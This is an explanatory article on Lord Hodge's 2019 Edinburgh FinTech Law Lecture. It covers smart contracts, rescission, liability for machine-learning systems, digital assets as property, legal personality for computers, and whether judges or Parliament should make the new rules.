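# Lord Hodge's 2019 Edinburgh FinTech Law Lecture on the potential and perils of financial technology

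## The speaker, the occasion and the legal background, to March 2019

Lord Hodge, then a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave *The Potential and Perils of Financial Technology* at the University of Edinburgh on 14 March 2019, as the first Edinburgh FinTech Law Lecture. The subtitle was "Can the Law adapt to cope?", and his answer was "yes, but it will require legislation". He added that regulation would have to be innovative and that countries would have to agree on legal and regulatory standards. British judges have developed much of the country's commercial law, but Hodge said they could not develop the law needed for fintech. He also suggested that the law might treat a computer as a legal person.

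### Lord Hodge and the Edinburgh event

Patrick Hodge was a commercial lawyer, and in his Edinburgh lecture he counted himself among the judges who "may be deficient in our knowledge of computer science". According to the UK Supreme Court's biography, *Lord Hodge*, he joined the Faculty of Advocates, the Scottish bar, in 1983 and became a Queen's Counsel, a senior advocate, in 1996. From 1997 to 2003 he was also a part-time member of the Scottish Law Commission, which reviews Scots law and recommends reforms. He was a judge in Scotland from 2005 to 2013, hearing commercial, tax and intellectual property cases among others, and joined the Supreme Court on 1 October 2013. He had therefore worked both on proposals to change the law and on cases that applied it, and the difference between those two jobs is central to what he said about fintech.

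He became the Court's Deputy President, its second most senior judge, in January 2020. In December 2024 he announced that he would step down a year later. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (JCPC), which shares its judges with the Supreme Court, published the statement as *Deputy President, The Right Hon Lord Hodge, to retire*. The UK Supreme Court's *Annual Report* (2026) confirms that he retired in December 2025. Lord Sales succeeded him in January 2026.

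The Edinburgh Centre for Commercial Law hosted the lecture in 2019, according to Edinburgh Law School's announcement, *The 1st Edinburgh FinTech Law Lecture* (2019). It ran from six to half past seven on a Thursday evening in the Adam Lecture Theatre in Old College, and was free and open to anyone who registered. Emilios Avgouleas, who held the university's chair in international banking law, moderated. The university posted a recording, *Edinburgh FinTech Law Lecture* (2019), eight days later, and the Supreme Court published a transcript with 35 footnotes, which give the sources of much of the material. A good deal of it came from Hodge himself, who had given an earlier version, *Financial Technology: Opportunities and Challenges to Law and Regulation*, in Shanghai on 26 October 2018.

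### The technology

Fintech is technology that firms use to provide or run financial services. Avgouleas, Chiu and Schammo, writing in 2019, listed automated investment advice and the use of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) among the main forms it takes for consumers and in markets. Hodge was mostly concerned with AI, the analysis of very large amounts of data, and distributed ledgers. He attributed their rise to much more powerful computers, data available on a new scale, cheaper storage, and more sophisticated software services.

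He defined AI as computer systems that can do tasks which traditionally needed human intelligence, or tasks that are beyond it. As a lawyer, he was most worried about machine learning, in which a program improves through experience with little or no human intervention. If a bank uses an ordinary program to decide on loans, somebody at the bank writes the rule, for example to refuse any applicant whose debts exceed half a year's income. With machine learning, the program derives a rule from past loans and repayments and may revise it as more data come in. If that rule causes harm, there may be nobody who chose it or can explain it. In Shanghai, Hodge warned that banks and their regulators might not understand how machines had reached their trading and investment decisions.

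A ledger is a record of who owns what. A bank keeps its own ledger, and its customers trust it to keep it honestly. With a distributed ledger, every participant in a network has an identical copy, and the network uses cryptography to check new entries. The best-known example is the blockchain behind Bitcoin, a digital currency that a person or group under the name Satoshi Nakamoto developed in about 2008 to let people pay each other without a bank. Each block of transactions contains a timestamp and a "hash" of the block before it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from data. Even a small change to the data gives a different string, so anyone who altered an old transaction would break the link to the next block, and other participants could see the break. The chain also shows how each coin passed from owner to owner, which prevents an owner from spending the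 same coin twice.

Bitcoin's ledger is "permissionless", meaning that any member of the public can make and verify entries. In a "permissioned" system, only authorised participants can do so. Hodge doubted that the future lay with permissionless currencies. He expected more from their underlying technology, and probably from digital currencies that central banks and mainstream financial institutions might issue. But people were already buying, selling and stealing Bitcoins, which raised the question of what kind of property they were. Lawyers now often use the term "digital asset" for a thing of value, such as a Bitcoin, that exists in an electronic system.

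A smart contract is a contract whose terms are in computer code and which a computer carries out automatically when set conditions occur. Hodge compared it to a vending machine, which delivers a snack when the customer puts money in. Neither side has to trust the other to perform, and neither can easily back out. In Shanghai he credited the comparison to a 1997 paper by Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract". A smart contract in Szabo's sense follows "if X, then Y" instructions that people wrote in advance, without machine learning, and the parties can know before they agree what it will do. Hodge thought that existing contract law could deal with most of the issues such contracts raise. He was much less sure about computers that work out the terms of a deal for themselves.

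### Scots law, English law and how each changes

The United Kingdom has no single body of private law, the law that governs dealings between people and businesses. Scotland kept its own law and courts when it united with England in 1707. Scots private law, like the legal systems of continental Europe, owes much to Roman law, an inheritance lawyers call "civilian". English law grew mainly out of the decisions of its own courts. The two systems often reach the same result in commercial cases, though sometimes by different reasoning. For example, English law usually treats a promise as a binding contract only if the other side gives something of value in return, called consideration, which Scots law does not require. The two systems also classify property differently, so a rule that settles the status of a Bitcoin in English law does not automatically apply in Scotland. The Supreme Court hears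 civil appeals from both countries, and Hodge was one of its two Scottish Justices.

Both systems also make people liable for some kinds of harm to others with whom they have no contract. This area of law is called tort in England and delict in Scotland. The leading case on negligence, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), came from Scotland. May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that, she said, had contained a decomposing snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to the consumer. It relied on the general principle that people must take reasonable care not to injure those whom they can foresee their actions will affect. Hodge referred to the case in his Edinburgh lecture when he asked who should pay for harm that an autonomous machine causes.

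*Donoghue* also illustrates the common law method, in which judges develop rules by deciding individual disputes. The House of Lords ruled on a case about one bottle of ginger beer, and over the following decades other judges extended or limited the principle as new kinds of accident and loss came before them. The method copes well with novelty, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Chancellor of the High Court in England, made the same point about fintech in a lecture that the National Law Review excerpted. He saw an opportunity for English law to support smart contracts and digital ledgers, because its principles suit "any developing commercial situation".

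A court can develop the common law only when somebody brings a case. It hears mainly from the parties, and it cannot run a public consultation or set up an insurance scheme. Parliament can do these things through legislation, and it can lay down rules before anyone has suffered a loss. But statutes take time to prepare, and a detailed one may fit badly once the technology has changed. Hodge and Vos were both senior commercial judges who wanted the UK to attract fintech business, but Vos stressed what the common law could already do, while Hodge stressed its limits.

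Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Human beings and companies both have it. If a company borrows money and fails, the lender normally has a claim against the company, not its shareholders. Since companies are legal persons, a legal person need not be conscious or alive, so a judge could raise the idea of legal personality for a computer without suggesting that computers think or feel.

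Hodge's Edinburgh lecture did not change the law, because a speech that a judge gives outside court binds nobody, unlike a court's ruling, which can bind lower courts. The Judiciary of Scotland's news pages, including *Deputy President of the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom* (2025), carry a standing note that published speeches reflect the judge's personal views unless otherwise stated. Hodge had added a similar disclaimer to the Shanghai text. What judges say or write outside court can still carry influence. In both lectures, Hodge himself relied on a 1984 article in which Lord Goff, an English judge, wrote that judges are there "to oil the wheels of commerce". In a speech, unlike in a judgment, Hodge could also discuss problems that no litigant had yet brought to court and recommend reforms that only Parliament could make.

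### From Shanghai to Edinburgh

Hodge had already covered much of the Edinburgh lecture's material in his Shanghai lecture at the East China University of Political Science and Law. There he explained smart contracts using the example of a vending machine, and pointed out that a court could not stop a smart contract in mid-performance. He asked who would be at fault when a computer's decision caused a loss, and whether legislation should make the developer liable or the firm that chose to use the system. He called for international rules because, when a ledger has copies in many countries, it is unclear which country's law applies and whose courts have jurisdiction. He hoped that some fintech operations might one day have legal consequences as familiar as those of a bill of lading, the document that traders have long used for goods at sea. Avgouleas suggested reading for the Shanghai lecture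 and advised on it, and Hodge thanked him in an endnote.

Much of the Shanghai text was financial history. Hodge described the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, the South Sea Bubble in England, the crash of 1929 and the crisis of 2008. He also described the Mississippi Company, whose shares rose more than nineteenfold under the Scottish financier John Law before they collapsed in 1720. He argued that cryptocurrencies could produce similar bubbles if governments left them unregulated. He had cut almost all of this by March 2019, although the fall in Bitcoin's price since the first lecture gave some new evidence for it. Bitcoin was at about $6,400 when he wrote the first lecture and about $3,800 when he wrote the second.

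The Edinburgh lecture left out the bubbles and covered domestic law more fully. In Shanghai, Hodge had not proposed making a computer a legal person or said that judges were unable to make the new rules. He had ended his questions about liability and fault there by saying that they needed attention "as the practicable uses of FinTech become clearer". In Edinburgh he no longer suggested waiting, but went through contract, delict and property in turn and said who should make the new rules. Some of the difference must be due to the audience, since cooperation between countries was a natural subject for a lecture in China, and reform of Scots and English law for one at a Scottish law school. Hodge also added a passage to the Edinburgh text criticising China's "social credit" system, with its blacklists and travel bans.

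Hodge also drew on a book that came out after his Shanghai lecture, *Robot Rules* (2018) by the English barrister Jacob Turner. Palgrave Macmillan released the e-book three days after that lecture and the print edition in November, with a 2019 copyright date. In a summary for lawyers, *Why we need robot rules*, Turner argued that AI needs rules of its own because, unlike every other technology, it can act independently and unpredictably. Hodge cited the book in six footnotes. He took from it a definition of AI, which he widened, and an estimate that algorithms made all the key decisions in 55% of trades on US equity markets. The book also has a chapter on legal personality for AI, which may well be the origin of Hodge's suggestion, although his footnotes at that point cite two court cases and not Turner.

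Both lectures drew on two 2017 papers by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system. Hodge took his definition of machine learning from one of them, and they were also his source for several risks to markets. Traders who adopt similar machine-learning strategies may buy or sell together and amplify a shock, which the Board called "herding". Criminals or insiders may exploit predictable patterns in automated trading to manipulate prices. If many banks depend on a few technology suppliers, the failure of one could disrupt the whole market. A more recent source was a paper on blockchain and securities trading by Avgouleas and Aggelos Kiayias, which appeared two weeks before Avgouleas moderated the lecture.

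Most recently, on 4 March 2019, Lord Burnett, the Lord Chief Justice and head of the judiciary in England and Wales, announced a group to advise senior judges on AI (Society for Computers & Law, *Lord Chief Justice announces AI Advisory Group*, 2019). Richard Susskind, the society's president, chaired its ten members, who included Vos. Burnett said that judges in Britain and elsewhere had paid "insufficient attention" to the effect of AI on the work of the courts. The group's remit was mostly the courts, including the training of judges, but it extended to the most pressing legal, ethical and economic effects of AI. Hodge welcomed the group and hoped that it would take up fintech or lead to another body that would.

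## The lecture of 14 March 2019: where existing law falls short

### Data, power and the speed of change

Hodge opened with a line from *Brexit: The Uncivil War*, a television drama by James Graham that Channel 4 had shown that January. In it the political strategist Dominic Cummings tells Arron Banks, a businessman who funded the campaign to leave the European Union, that "data is power". Hodge said the same was true of AI, and asked whether law and regulation could cope with the financial industry's use of both.

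Lord Hodge had widened Turner's definition of AI to include tasks beyond human intelligence because machines had already beaten the best human players of chess and Go. He did not spell out the legal consequence. If a machine does a job that people also do, a court can ask what a careful person would have done in its place. That comparison helps much less if the machine has found a pattern in millions of transactions that no person could have found.

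Some of his examples came from outside finance. Police in Durham were trying out a program that advised them whether to keep a suspect in custody or grant bail. China's "social credit" system could draw on data on people's friends, health, shopping and choice of newspaper. Hodge cited a Guardian report that by the end of 2018 Chinese courts had stopped people from taking flights 17.5 million times and trains 5.5 million times. He said that Western governments had not sought such control, but he worried about the misuse of data in decisions on credit and health insurance. He also found the US indictment of the Internet Research Agency "sobering". Prosecutors alleged that the Russian organisation had employed hundreds of people to spread distrust online before the 2016 presidential election.

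To show how fast technology was moving, Hodge used an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, citing Turner's book for it. According to the estimate, AI was changing the world ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution had and at 300 times the scale, and so was having roughly 3,000 times the impact. The last number proves little, because impact has no unit and the estimate, as Hodge gave it, does not define scale, which could mean people, money or machines. It is also unclear why anyone should multiply speed by scale. A change that reaches everybody in ten years instead of a hundred is ten times faster, but it does not necessarily affect them ten times as much. Hodge had to show only that new financial products can arrive faster than legislation.

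### Benefits and risks in finance

A lender with more data can decide more quickly whether a borrower is likely to repay, and may be able to lend to people with no credit history. Insurers can price risks better, and a bank whose customers talk to chatbots needs fewer branches and staff. Hodge attributed to fintech's advocates the claim that customers would benefit through lower fees and cheaper loans. He cited an estimate, quoted by the World Bank, that distributed ledgers could save the financial sector $15–20 billion a year. He also said that small trials under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, had shown that digital tokens could make international money transfers cheaper and faster.

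Ledgers might also make markets safer. In derivatives trading, a central counterparty stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that either will default. There are only a few of these firms, so the failure of one could be disastrous, and governments may feel obliged to rescue it. Avgouleas and Kiayias argued that a shared ledger could make traders less dependent on central counterparties. Hodge mentioned that securities exchanges in Canada and Australia already intended to move to blockchain systems. The Australian exchange gave up its plan in 2022. Lord Hamblen, by then a Justice of the Supreme Court himself, used this failure in *Smart Contracts* (2024) to show that a technology may work and still be very hard to introduce.

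Hodge doubted that permissionless currencies had a future. Bitcoin's computers compete to solve a mathematical puzzle for the right to add the next block, and by one estimate they used as much electricity as the Republic of Ireland. Hackers had stolen $927 million from coin exchanges in the first ten months of 2018. After the founder of the exchange QuadrigaCX died suddenly, customers reportedly lost access to as much as $190 million because nobody else could open his encrypted laptop. These losses occurred at exchanges, and Hodge acknowledged that the ledger itself might never have been breached. He thought a trusted institution that controlled changes to a ledger could keep an accurate record at no great expense. In February 2019 J.P. Morgan had announced a successful test of its own digital coin, but such a system gives up Nakamoto's original aim of doing without a bank.

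Some of the dangers he listed involve a wrong to a particular person. An algorithm might refuse people loans or insurance on grounds that discrimination law forbids, or a company might combine data sets and identify people whose records were supposed to be anonymous. But herding and dependence on a few suppliers, the market risks he took from the Financial Stability Board, can arise when no firm has acted unlawfully. If a hundred funds use similar programs that sell when prices fall by 5%, each sale may be prudent, but together they could turn a small fall into a crash. Likewise, each bank may have good reasons to choose the same supplier. Contract and tort mostly settle what one party owes another, so they offer little protection against either risk, and regulators have to deal with both.

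### Smart contracts and the objective test

Hodge began with contract law because of its importance in financial transactions. English and Scots courts decide whether people meant to make a contract, and what it means, by looking at what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable observer. A trader who signs an agreement while privately intending to ignore it still has to perform it. By the same test, people who choose to deal through a smart contract have agreed to the results of its "if-then" logic, including results they never considered. Hodge's one condition was that somebody must be able to explain the program to the judge. He did not expect the English requirement of consideration to cause much difficulty. If it did, courts could use estoppel, a group of rules that can stop people from going back on a position others have relied on.

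His account leaves open what happens when a program does something that neither side expected. Hamblen gave the example of an instruction to buy a newspaper and, if the shop has eggs, to "get a dozen". A person would come home with one newspaper and twelve eggs, but a computer would buy twelve newspapers. If the parties agreed to whatever the program does, the buyer has to accept the twelve newspapers.

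The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, rejected that conclusion in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021). It proposed that judges ask what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who knows the programming language. In its example, a contract written entirely in code requires Bob's account to pay Alice 10 Ether, a digital currency, every week. An unforeseen upgrade to the language makes the program pay only five in the third week. Bob says he owed only what the program paid. Under the proposed test, Alice can reply that a competent reader would have understood the code as an instruction to pay 10, so Bob is in breach. The Commission made an exception for terms that exist only in machine code, which even an expert cannot read and which therefore mean whatever the code does when a computer runs it.

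Arya (2021) wrote in *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts* that contracts written entirely in code raise the most difficulties. Many smart contracts will have some or all of their terms in ordinary language, which a court can read in the usual way. The Law Commission concluded on its project page, *Smart contracts*, that English law can support smart contracts without a new statute, if judges develop it gradually in places. This agrees with Hodge's own view of simple smart contracts, so his case for legislation has to rest on other problems.

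### Undoing a smart contract

Rescission allows a person who made a contract because of another's fraud or misrepresentation to set it aside, and each side then gives back what it received. Hodge thought that a smart contract could not be rescinded because nobody could annul it or halt it partway through. According to a footnote, undoing a completed contract on a blockchain would require the network to go back to a point before the contract, start a new branch of the chain there (a "fork"), and rebuild the later record without the disputed transaction.

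Hodge suggested that a court could instead declare that fraud had induced the contract and order the recipient to transfer the property back. The law of unjust enrichment would have to develop to allow this, because it makes people give up gains that they have no legal ground for keeping, and a contract that is still in force normally provides one. He therefore wanted the law to reverse the effects of a contract "which has not been rescinded".

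Undoing a smart contract is less difficult than Lord Hodge made it sound, because a court can undo the contract without undoing the program. Suppose a fraudster persuades a buyer to pay 100 tokens, through a smart contract, for shares that do not exist. A court cannot remove the payment from the blockchain, but it can hold that the contract no longer binds the buyer and order the fraudster to send 100 tokens back. The blockchain will then show both payments.

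The Law Commission reached much the same answer in 2021. According to *Smart Contracts* (Castle, 2022), a barrister's guide to the Commission's advice, the Commission proposed that a court could either order an "equal and opposite" transaction on the ledger or value the benefits in money and order repayment outside it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* explains that once the contract is void, the claimant can seek restitution for unjust enrichment in the normal way. So the claimant gets the re-transfer that Hodge wanted, but without a new rule for contracts that remain in force. *Unravelling Smart Contracts*, an article in the Manitoba Law Journal, likewise predicts that Canadian courts will use rescission and restitution after a smart contract has run, and expresses hope that they can apply the existing remedy liberally.

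A second payment is still an imperfect substitute for rescission. Rescission normally treats the parties as if they had never made the deal, but the ledger will still show that the fraudster once held the tokens. The lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out that this could affect somebody's tax or trigger a default under another contract, which might also be a smart contract. If the program stopped halfway, the second transaction may not mirror the first. Castle did not think either of the Commission's methods amounted to real "unwinding". Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says* quotes the Commission's warning that a court might have to be "flexible and creative". The parties to a blockchain contract may also use pseudonyms, and an order to repay achieves little if nobody can find the fraudster. The Commission's advice covers only England and Wales,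 so a Scottish court might have to reach the same result in a different way.

Hodge's objection is stronger for contracts that are still running. Hamblen compared a smart contract to "a runaway train", and expected most disputes to reach court after performance. A court can order a party to stop a payment, but as Castle explained, the order will achieve nothing unless the program has a way to stop. Castle advised parties to insist on one. In *Fintech and the law*, a reply to the lecture, Andrew Dunkley, who worked at the law firm BLM, had argued that if rescission is technically hard, that is due as much to the design of the system as to any problem with the law. Hodge's preference for ledgers controlled by institutions weakens his objection further, since the operator of such a ledger could have the power to stop or correct a transaction. His point about rescission applies best to the permissionless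 systems that he expected to fade.

### Contracts between learning machines

Hodge saw much greater problems if businesses let machine-learning programs negotiate with each other. The programs might agree on terms that no human had chosen or even seen. He imagined one of the businesses objecting, like Aeneas to Dido in Virgil's *Aeneid*, "that wasn't the deal". The law could hold businesses to bargains made by machines they had willingly used, and he warned of possible chaos if a bank could walk away from such bargains. But he did not think that existing contract law clearly made them binding.

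Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) sets out the difficulty in more detail. A contract normally needs an offer by one side and an acceptance by the other. English law already allows a machine to make an offer without its owner's knowledge, as a ticket machine does, but in that case a human customer accepts. If two programs deal with each other, both owners may be unaware that there is anything to accept. On an exchange this does not matter, because the members have agreed to rules that make the trades binding. Outside an exchange, one could say that the owners consented in advance by starting their programs. That is plausible if each program follows fixed instructions, such as to buy at any price below £10, but much less so if the program works out its own terms, which its owner could not have known when starting it.

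The law firm wanted policymakers to confirm that such contracts can be binding, but to leave judges to decide when a machine's mistake should release a party. The Law Commission preferred to let the courts develop the law of mistake, and advised them to look at what the programmer knew, an approach it took from a 2020 ruling in Singapore. Norton Rose Fulbright summarised the reasoning: a program operates only on its programmer's instructions. That reasoning works for "if-then" code but is a weak basis for deciding cases about a program that has learned its strategy from data, so the advice did not really answer Hodge's harder question.

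Hodge admitted that the idea of companies letting computers make their own contracts might sound "rather fanciful", but supported it with the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw within 24 hours because users had learned how to make it send racist and neo-Nazi messages. Tay did not make contracts, so it is an imperfect example, but it shows that outsiders can manipulate a system that learns from them. A dishonest trading partner might likewise try to teach a program to accept bad bargains.

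### Liability for harm

Firms that deal with each other can agree by contract who will pay if an AI system causes a loss. Anyone outside the contract has to rely on tort or delict, unjust enrichment or a statute. A claimant in negligence generally has to show not only the foresight and lack of care that mattered in *Donoghue v Stevenson* but also a sufficiently close relationship with the defendant, known as proximity. English judges have traditionally described the reasonable person as the man on the Clapham omnibus. Hodge joked that it would not be enough to replace him with a "reasonable bot on the San Francisco tramcar".

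The foresight test depends on whether a person could have thought about a danger and acted differently, and the proximity test on whom that person should have had in mind. A program does not consider its neighbours in that sense. A court can instead examine the people behind it, for example by considering whether a bank tested its trading program properly. But if the bank tested it carefully and the program later learned to do something that no reasonable test would have revealed, the victim has suffered a loss without anyone having been negligent.

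Legal tests based on a person's state of mind are even harder to apply. Fraud depends on what the person who made a false statement knew or believed. Other economic wrongs, such as conspiracy or persuading someone to break a contract, require an intention to cause harm. If a program learns to place false orders because they move prices in its favour, there may be no person who had the necessary state of mind.

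Parliament had already legislated for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a vehicle that is driving itself injures somebody or damages property, the insurer pays, or the owner does if there is no insurance. Hodge did not think this rule could simply be copied for finance, because causing financial loss is often lawful. A pedestrian's broken leg is clearly the kind of harm the law should prevent. But a bank that offers cheaper loans takes customers from its rivals, and a trader who predicts prices well makes money at other traders' expense. A rule that made firms pay for every loss their machines caused would penalise them for competing. Legislators would therefore have to decide which losses are wrongful before deciding who should pay for them.

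Hodge then asked who should be liable. The producer designed the system and may be best able to correct a defect, but may have no control over how a bank uses it or what data the bank gives it. The owner or operator chose to use the system and profits from it, but may not understand how it works. Hodge also left open whether liability should be strict, so that the victim need not prove fault, or should depend on whether a human being could reasonably have foreseen the risk. Under a foresight test, the less predictable a machine-learning program is, the easier it may be for its owner to escape liability. Strict liability avoids that problem, but exposes firms to losses that they could not have prevented and may be unable to insure against. Hodge said that these were questions of policy and that the common law had no "ready-made answers".

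### Property and intellectual property

Hodge followed the FCA in not treating Bitcoin as money. Its price was too unstable for people to measure or store value in it, and fewer than 600 merchants in the UK accepted such tokens. But something can be property without being money, and whether a Bitcoin is property matters a great deal. If an exchange fails, customers who still own the Bitcoins it holds may be able to take them back, but those who have only a claim for the Bitcoins' value may have to share what is left with the other creditors.

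English law traditionally divides personal property into things in possession, such as a car, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by suing. A Bitcoin is not a physical object, and its holder usually has no debtor to sue. The Financial Markets Law Committee, a group that studies legal uncertainty in financial markets, suggested in 2018 that the law could recognise "virtual choses in possession" ("chose" is the old legal word for a thing), which would treat digital assets rather like physical objects.

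The suggestion is harder to apply in Scotland, where property law has what Hodge called "a strong civilian framework". He said that Scots law would have to recognise a new form of intangible moveable property ("moveable" is the Scots term for property other than land and buildings). Scots law already recognised intangible property such as debts and copyrights, but a Bitcoin is neither a right against a particular person, as a debt is, nor a right created by statute, as a copyright is. Hodge did not describe the rules for the new form of property, such as how ownership would pass or whether someone who bought a stolen token in good faith could keep it.

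He also wanted lawyers to reconsider how investors hold ordinary shares and bonds. An investor often appears only in the records of a broker, which may hold the securities through another firm that has an account with the registered holder. Lawyers had argued for years about what rights the investor has if one of the firms in this chain fails. Some hoped that a ledger could shorten the chain by recording the investor's interest directly. But a ledger cannot settle the investor's rights by itself, because the law still needs a rule on whether an entry proves ownership.

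Hodge's last question about property was who owns what a machine creates. If a program drafts a new contract, there may be copyright in the text, and if it invents something useful, there may be a patent. The UK's copyright Act was passed in 1988 (misdated 1998 in the transcript), long before anyone used machine learning to write contracts. It treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for creating a computer-generated work as its author. With a bank's AI system, that person might be the developer who built it, the bank that paid for it or the employee who set it to work. Hodge expected disputes, particularly if a machine had made some of the arrangements itself. He considered legal personality for machines partly because they could then own the rights.

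## The lecture's proposals and how lawyers responded in 2019

### Compensation and insurance

If a machine causes a loss and nobody was at fault, the victims still need compensation. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault. Hodge called a similar scheme for fintech, funded by a levy or by taxes, "a non-starter", because the economic losses could be much larger than those from personal injuries.

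Hodge saw more scope for compulsory insurance on the model of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which could pay victims without proof of fault, but he thought the amount of cover would be a difficulty. UK drivers must insure against property damage only up to £1.2 million, and he thought losses from financial transactions would be much larger. He also doubted that many insurers would offer cover unless the products were standardised and could be legally certified. Motor insurers can set their prices from the records of millions of accidents, but insurers would have no such records for one bank's private trading program, especially if it changed as it learned. If several banks used the same program, all the claims might arrive on the same day. Hodge said that these questions could be answered, but he did not suggest a figure for the amount of cover.

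### A computer as a legal person

His other idea was to make the computer a legal person. Hodge called this "one option" and suggested that lawyers "explore" it. The passage takes up about one page of a 20-page transcript. The law would create the person by registration, as it does with a company. The machine or its owner would have to insure against claims by third parties. The machine would own any intellectual property it created, and a bank would own the machine. The bank's licence, or regulation in general, could make it responsible for malfunctions, for example if the bank had helped to design the algorithm.

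Hodge admitted that the idea might sound far-fetched and offered three precedents. One was the corporation sole, an office that is a legal person distinct from whoever holds it. The usual example is a bishopric, whose land belongs to the office and so does not have to change hands when a bishop dies.

Another was *Salomon v A Salomon and Co Ltd* (1897). Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, turned his business into a company with 20,007 shares. His wife and children held six of them, one each, and he held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. The House of Lords held that he did not have to, because the company was a separate person even though he controlled it.

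The last was the 1991 case about a ruined temple, which Hodge described as "little more than a pile of stones". The temple claimed a bronze statue of the god Shiva that the police had seized in London. The case note *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* explains that the Court of Appeal let the temple sue out of respect for Indian law, which treated it as a person, although a temple in England could not have sued. Lord Justice Purchas said that English law required "an essentially animate content in a legal person". *Bumper* therefore gives little support to the idea that English law will accept lifeless objects as persons, and if anything it suggests that a computer could become a legal person only through legislation. But Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, cited it to show that if one country made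 AI systems legal persons, others would probably recognise them.

The precedents show that the law can create such a person. Chesterman accepted this but argued that it does not follow that the law should. In all three cases, human beings acted for the legal person: the bishop for the bishopric, Salomon for his company and a representative under Indian law for the temple. Somebody would likewise have to instruct the computer's lawyers and decide whether to settle a claim. Hodge did not say whether he had in mind the bank or the program itself. If the bank did this, the computer would be much like one of the bank's subsidiaries. If the program did it alone, none of the three precedents would cover the case.

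The European Parliament had already suggested "electronic personality" for robots in February 2017. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), more recent official documents have tended to warn against treating AI as if it were human, and a 2021 survey of American court decisions found little support among judges for extending legal personality. The Law Commission discussed the idea again in 2025.

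### Who would pay for a £50 million loss?

In a hypothetical case, a bank registers a trading program as a legal person and insures it for £1.2 million, the motor insurance figure that Hodge cited but did not propose for fintech. The program malfunctions and loses outside investors £50 million, and a court holds the program liable. The insurer pays £1.2 million, or 2.4% of the loss. The investors can then claim against the program's own property, which might be some copyrights and whatever money the bank has left in the program's account.

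That could leave nearly all of the other £48.8 million unpaid. If the law treated the bank like a shareholder, the bank, like Salomon, would owe nothing. Under Hodge's scheme, the bank would pay if its licence or the regulations required it. But his only example was a bank that had helped to design the algorithm. A bank that had bought the program ready-made might not have to pay, and the investors would then need another rule that let them sue the supplier.

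If the law instead makes the bank pay the whole £48.8 million, the investors are safe as long as the bank is solvent. But a rule that let them sue the bank directly would protect them just as well, so registering the program gains them very little. If the bank does not have to pay, it can take the program's profits and leave the losses to a "person" that has no money. Chesterman warned that legal personality would create this incentive to shift risk. Company law allows some of that risk-shifting to encourage investment, and a lender who sees "Ltd" after a company's name can ask for a guarantee. But investors who lose money because a program has distorted the market price may never have dealt with it, and so could not have asked for one.

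Lord Sales, then also a Justice of the Supreme Court, discussed the problem in a London lecture that November, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Sales 2019). He mentioned Turner's name for it, the "Robots as Liability Shields" objection. He thought the law could combine personality with compulsory insurance, for which he cited Hodge, and with vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Vicarious liability would make the bank pay the £48.8 million, but only by removing the separation between the bank and its machine.

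The example also assumes that the program was liable. Legal personality gives the investors a defendant, but it does not establish which losses are wrongful or what a program "knew" when it made a false statement. Courts can usually decide what a company knew by looking at what its directors or staff knew, but they would need a new test for a program that acted alone.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) recommends a more practical course for the near term: traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and required financial security against possible harm. A bank that had to put up £50 million before switching the program on could pay all the investors in the example, without anyone registering the program as a person.

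### Judges or Parliament?

Hodge thought it impracticable to create a legal regime for fintech through case law. "The judiciary does not have the institutional competence to do so," he said. Judges have long made what he called "interstitial" law, which fills gaps between existing rules. But he thought fintech needed larger changes, based on consultation and on expertise from several disciplines, and a court cannot arrange either.

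The judge in the £50 million case could decide whether the bank has to pay, but could not carry out Hodge's own proposals, such as opening a register of machines, setting a minimum level of insurance or creating a body to certify trading programs. Hodge thought that producing the legislation would probably take a larger collaboration than the Lord Chief Justice's advisory group, and one that included the government.

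The argument is less convincing for contract and property, where the courts can make a new rule without a new public body. *Donoghue v Stevenson* did much more than fill a gap, and the House of Lords decided it without a public consultation. Seven weeks after the Edinburgh lecture, Vos (2019), in *Cryptoassets as property*, quoted Hodge's passage on institutional competence and took a different view. He said that a complete statutory regime would need a Law Commission report, a consultation and a long passage through Parliament, at a time when politics was far from normal. He preferred to legislate only where the existing law was a fundamental obstacle, "leaving the common law to do the rest". He called this approach "adventurous" because Hodge and others doubted that the common law could do this.

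Vos pointed out that judges had dealt with new financial assets before. In 1770 Lord Mansfield held that East India Company stock was not money, and called it "a new species of property". But Vos also discussed a 2014 case, *Your Response v Datateam*, that fits Hodge's argument better. The Court of Appeal refused to treat an electronic database as something a person could possess. Lord Justice Moore-Bick saw "a powerful case" for a third category of property but thought that only Parliament should make such a large change. Another judge worried about the effect on creditors and on the law of theft.

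Vos and Hodge differed more in tone than in substance. Vos accepted that Parliament might have to declare digital assets to be property, and Hodge never suggested that judges should stop developing the law. Vos also dealt with an easier subject, digital assets and contracts written in code. In his lecture he did not discuss who should pay when a machine-learning program causes a loss, or address insurance and certification, where the case for legislation is strongest.

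### Sandboxes and international rules

Hodge doubted that the public would trust banks and technology companies to regulate themselves, though he saw some use for statements of ethical standards. He wanted regulation that protected consumers and markets without stifling new products, and he praised the FCA's regulatory sandbox, which dates from 2015. In a sandbox, a firm tests a product on a small number of real customers under a temporary exemption from some rules. The firm sets money aside to compensate them for any losses, and the regulator helps work out what safeguards the product needs before it goes on general sale.

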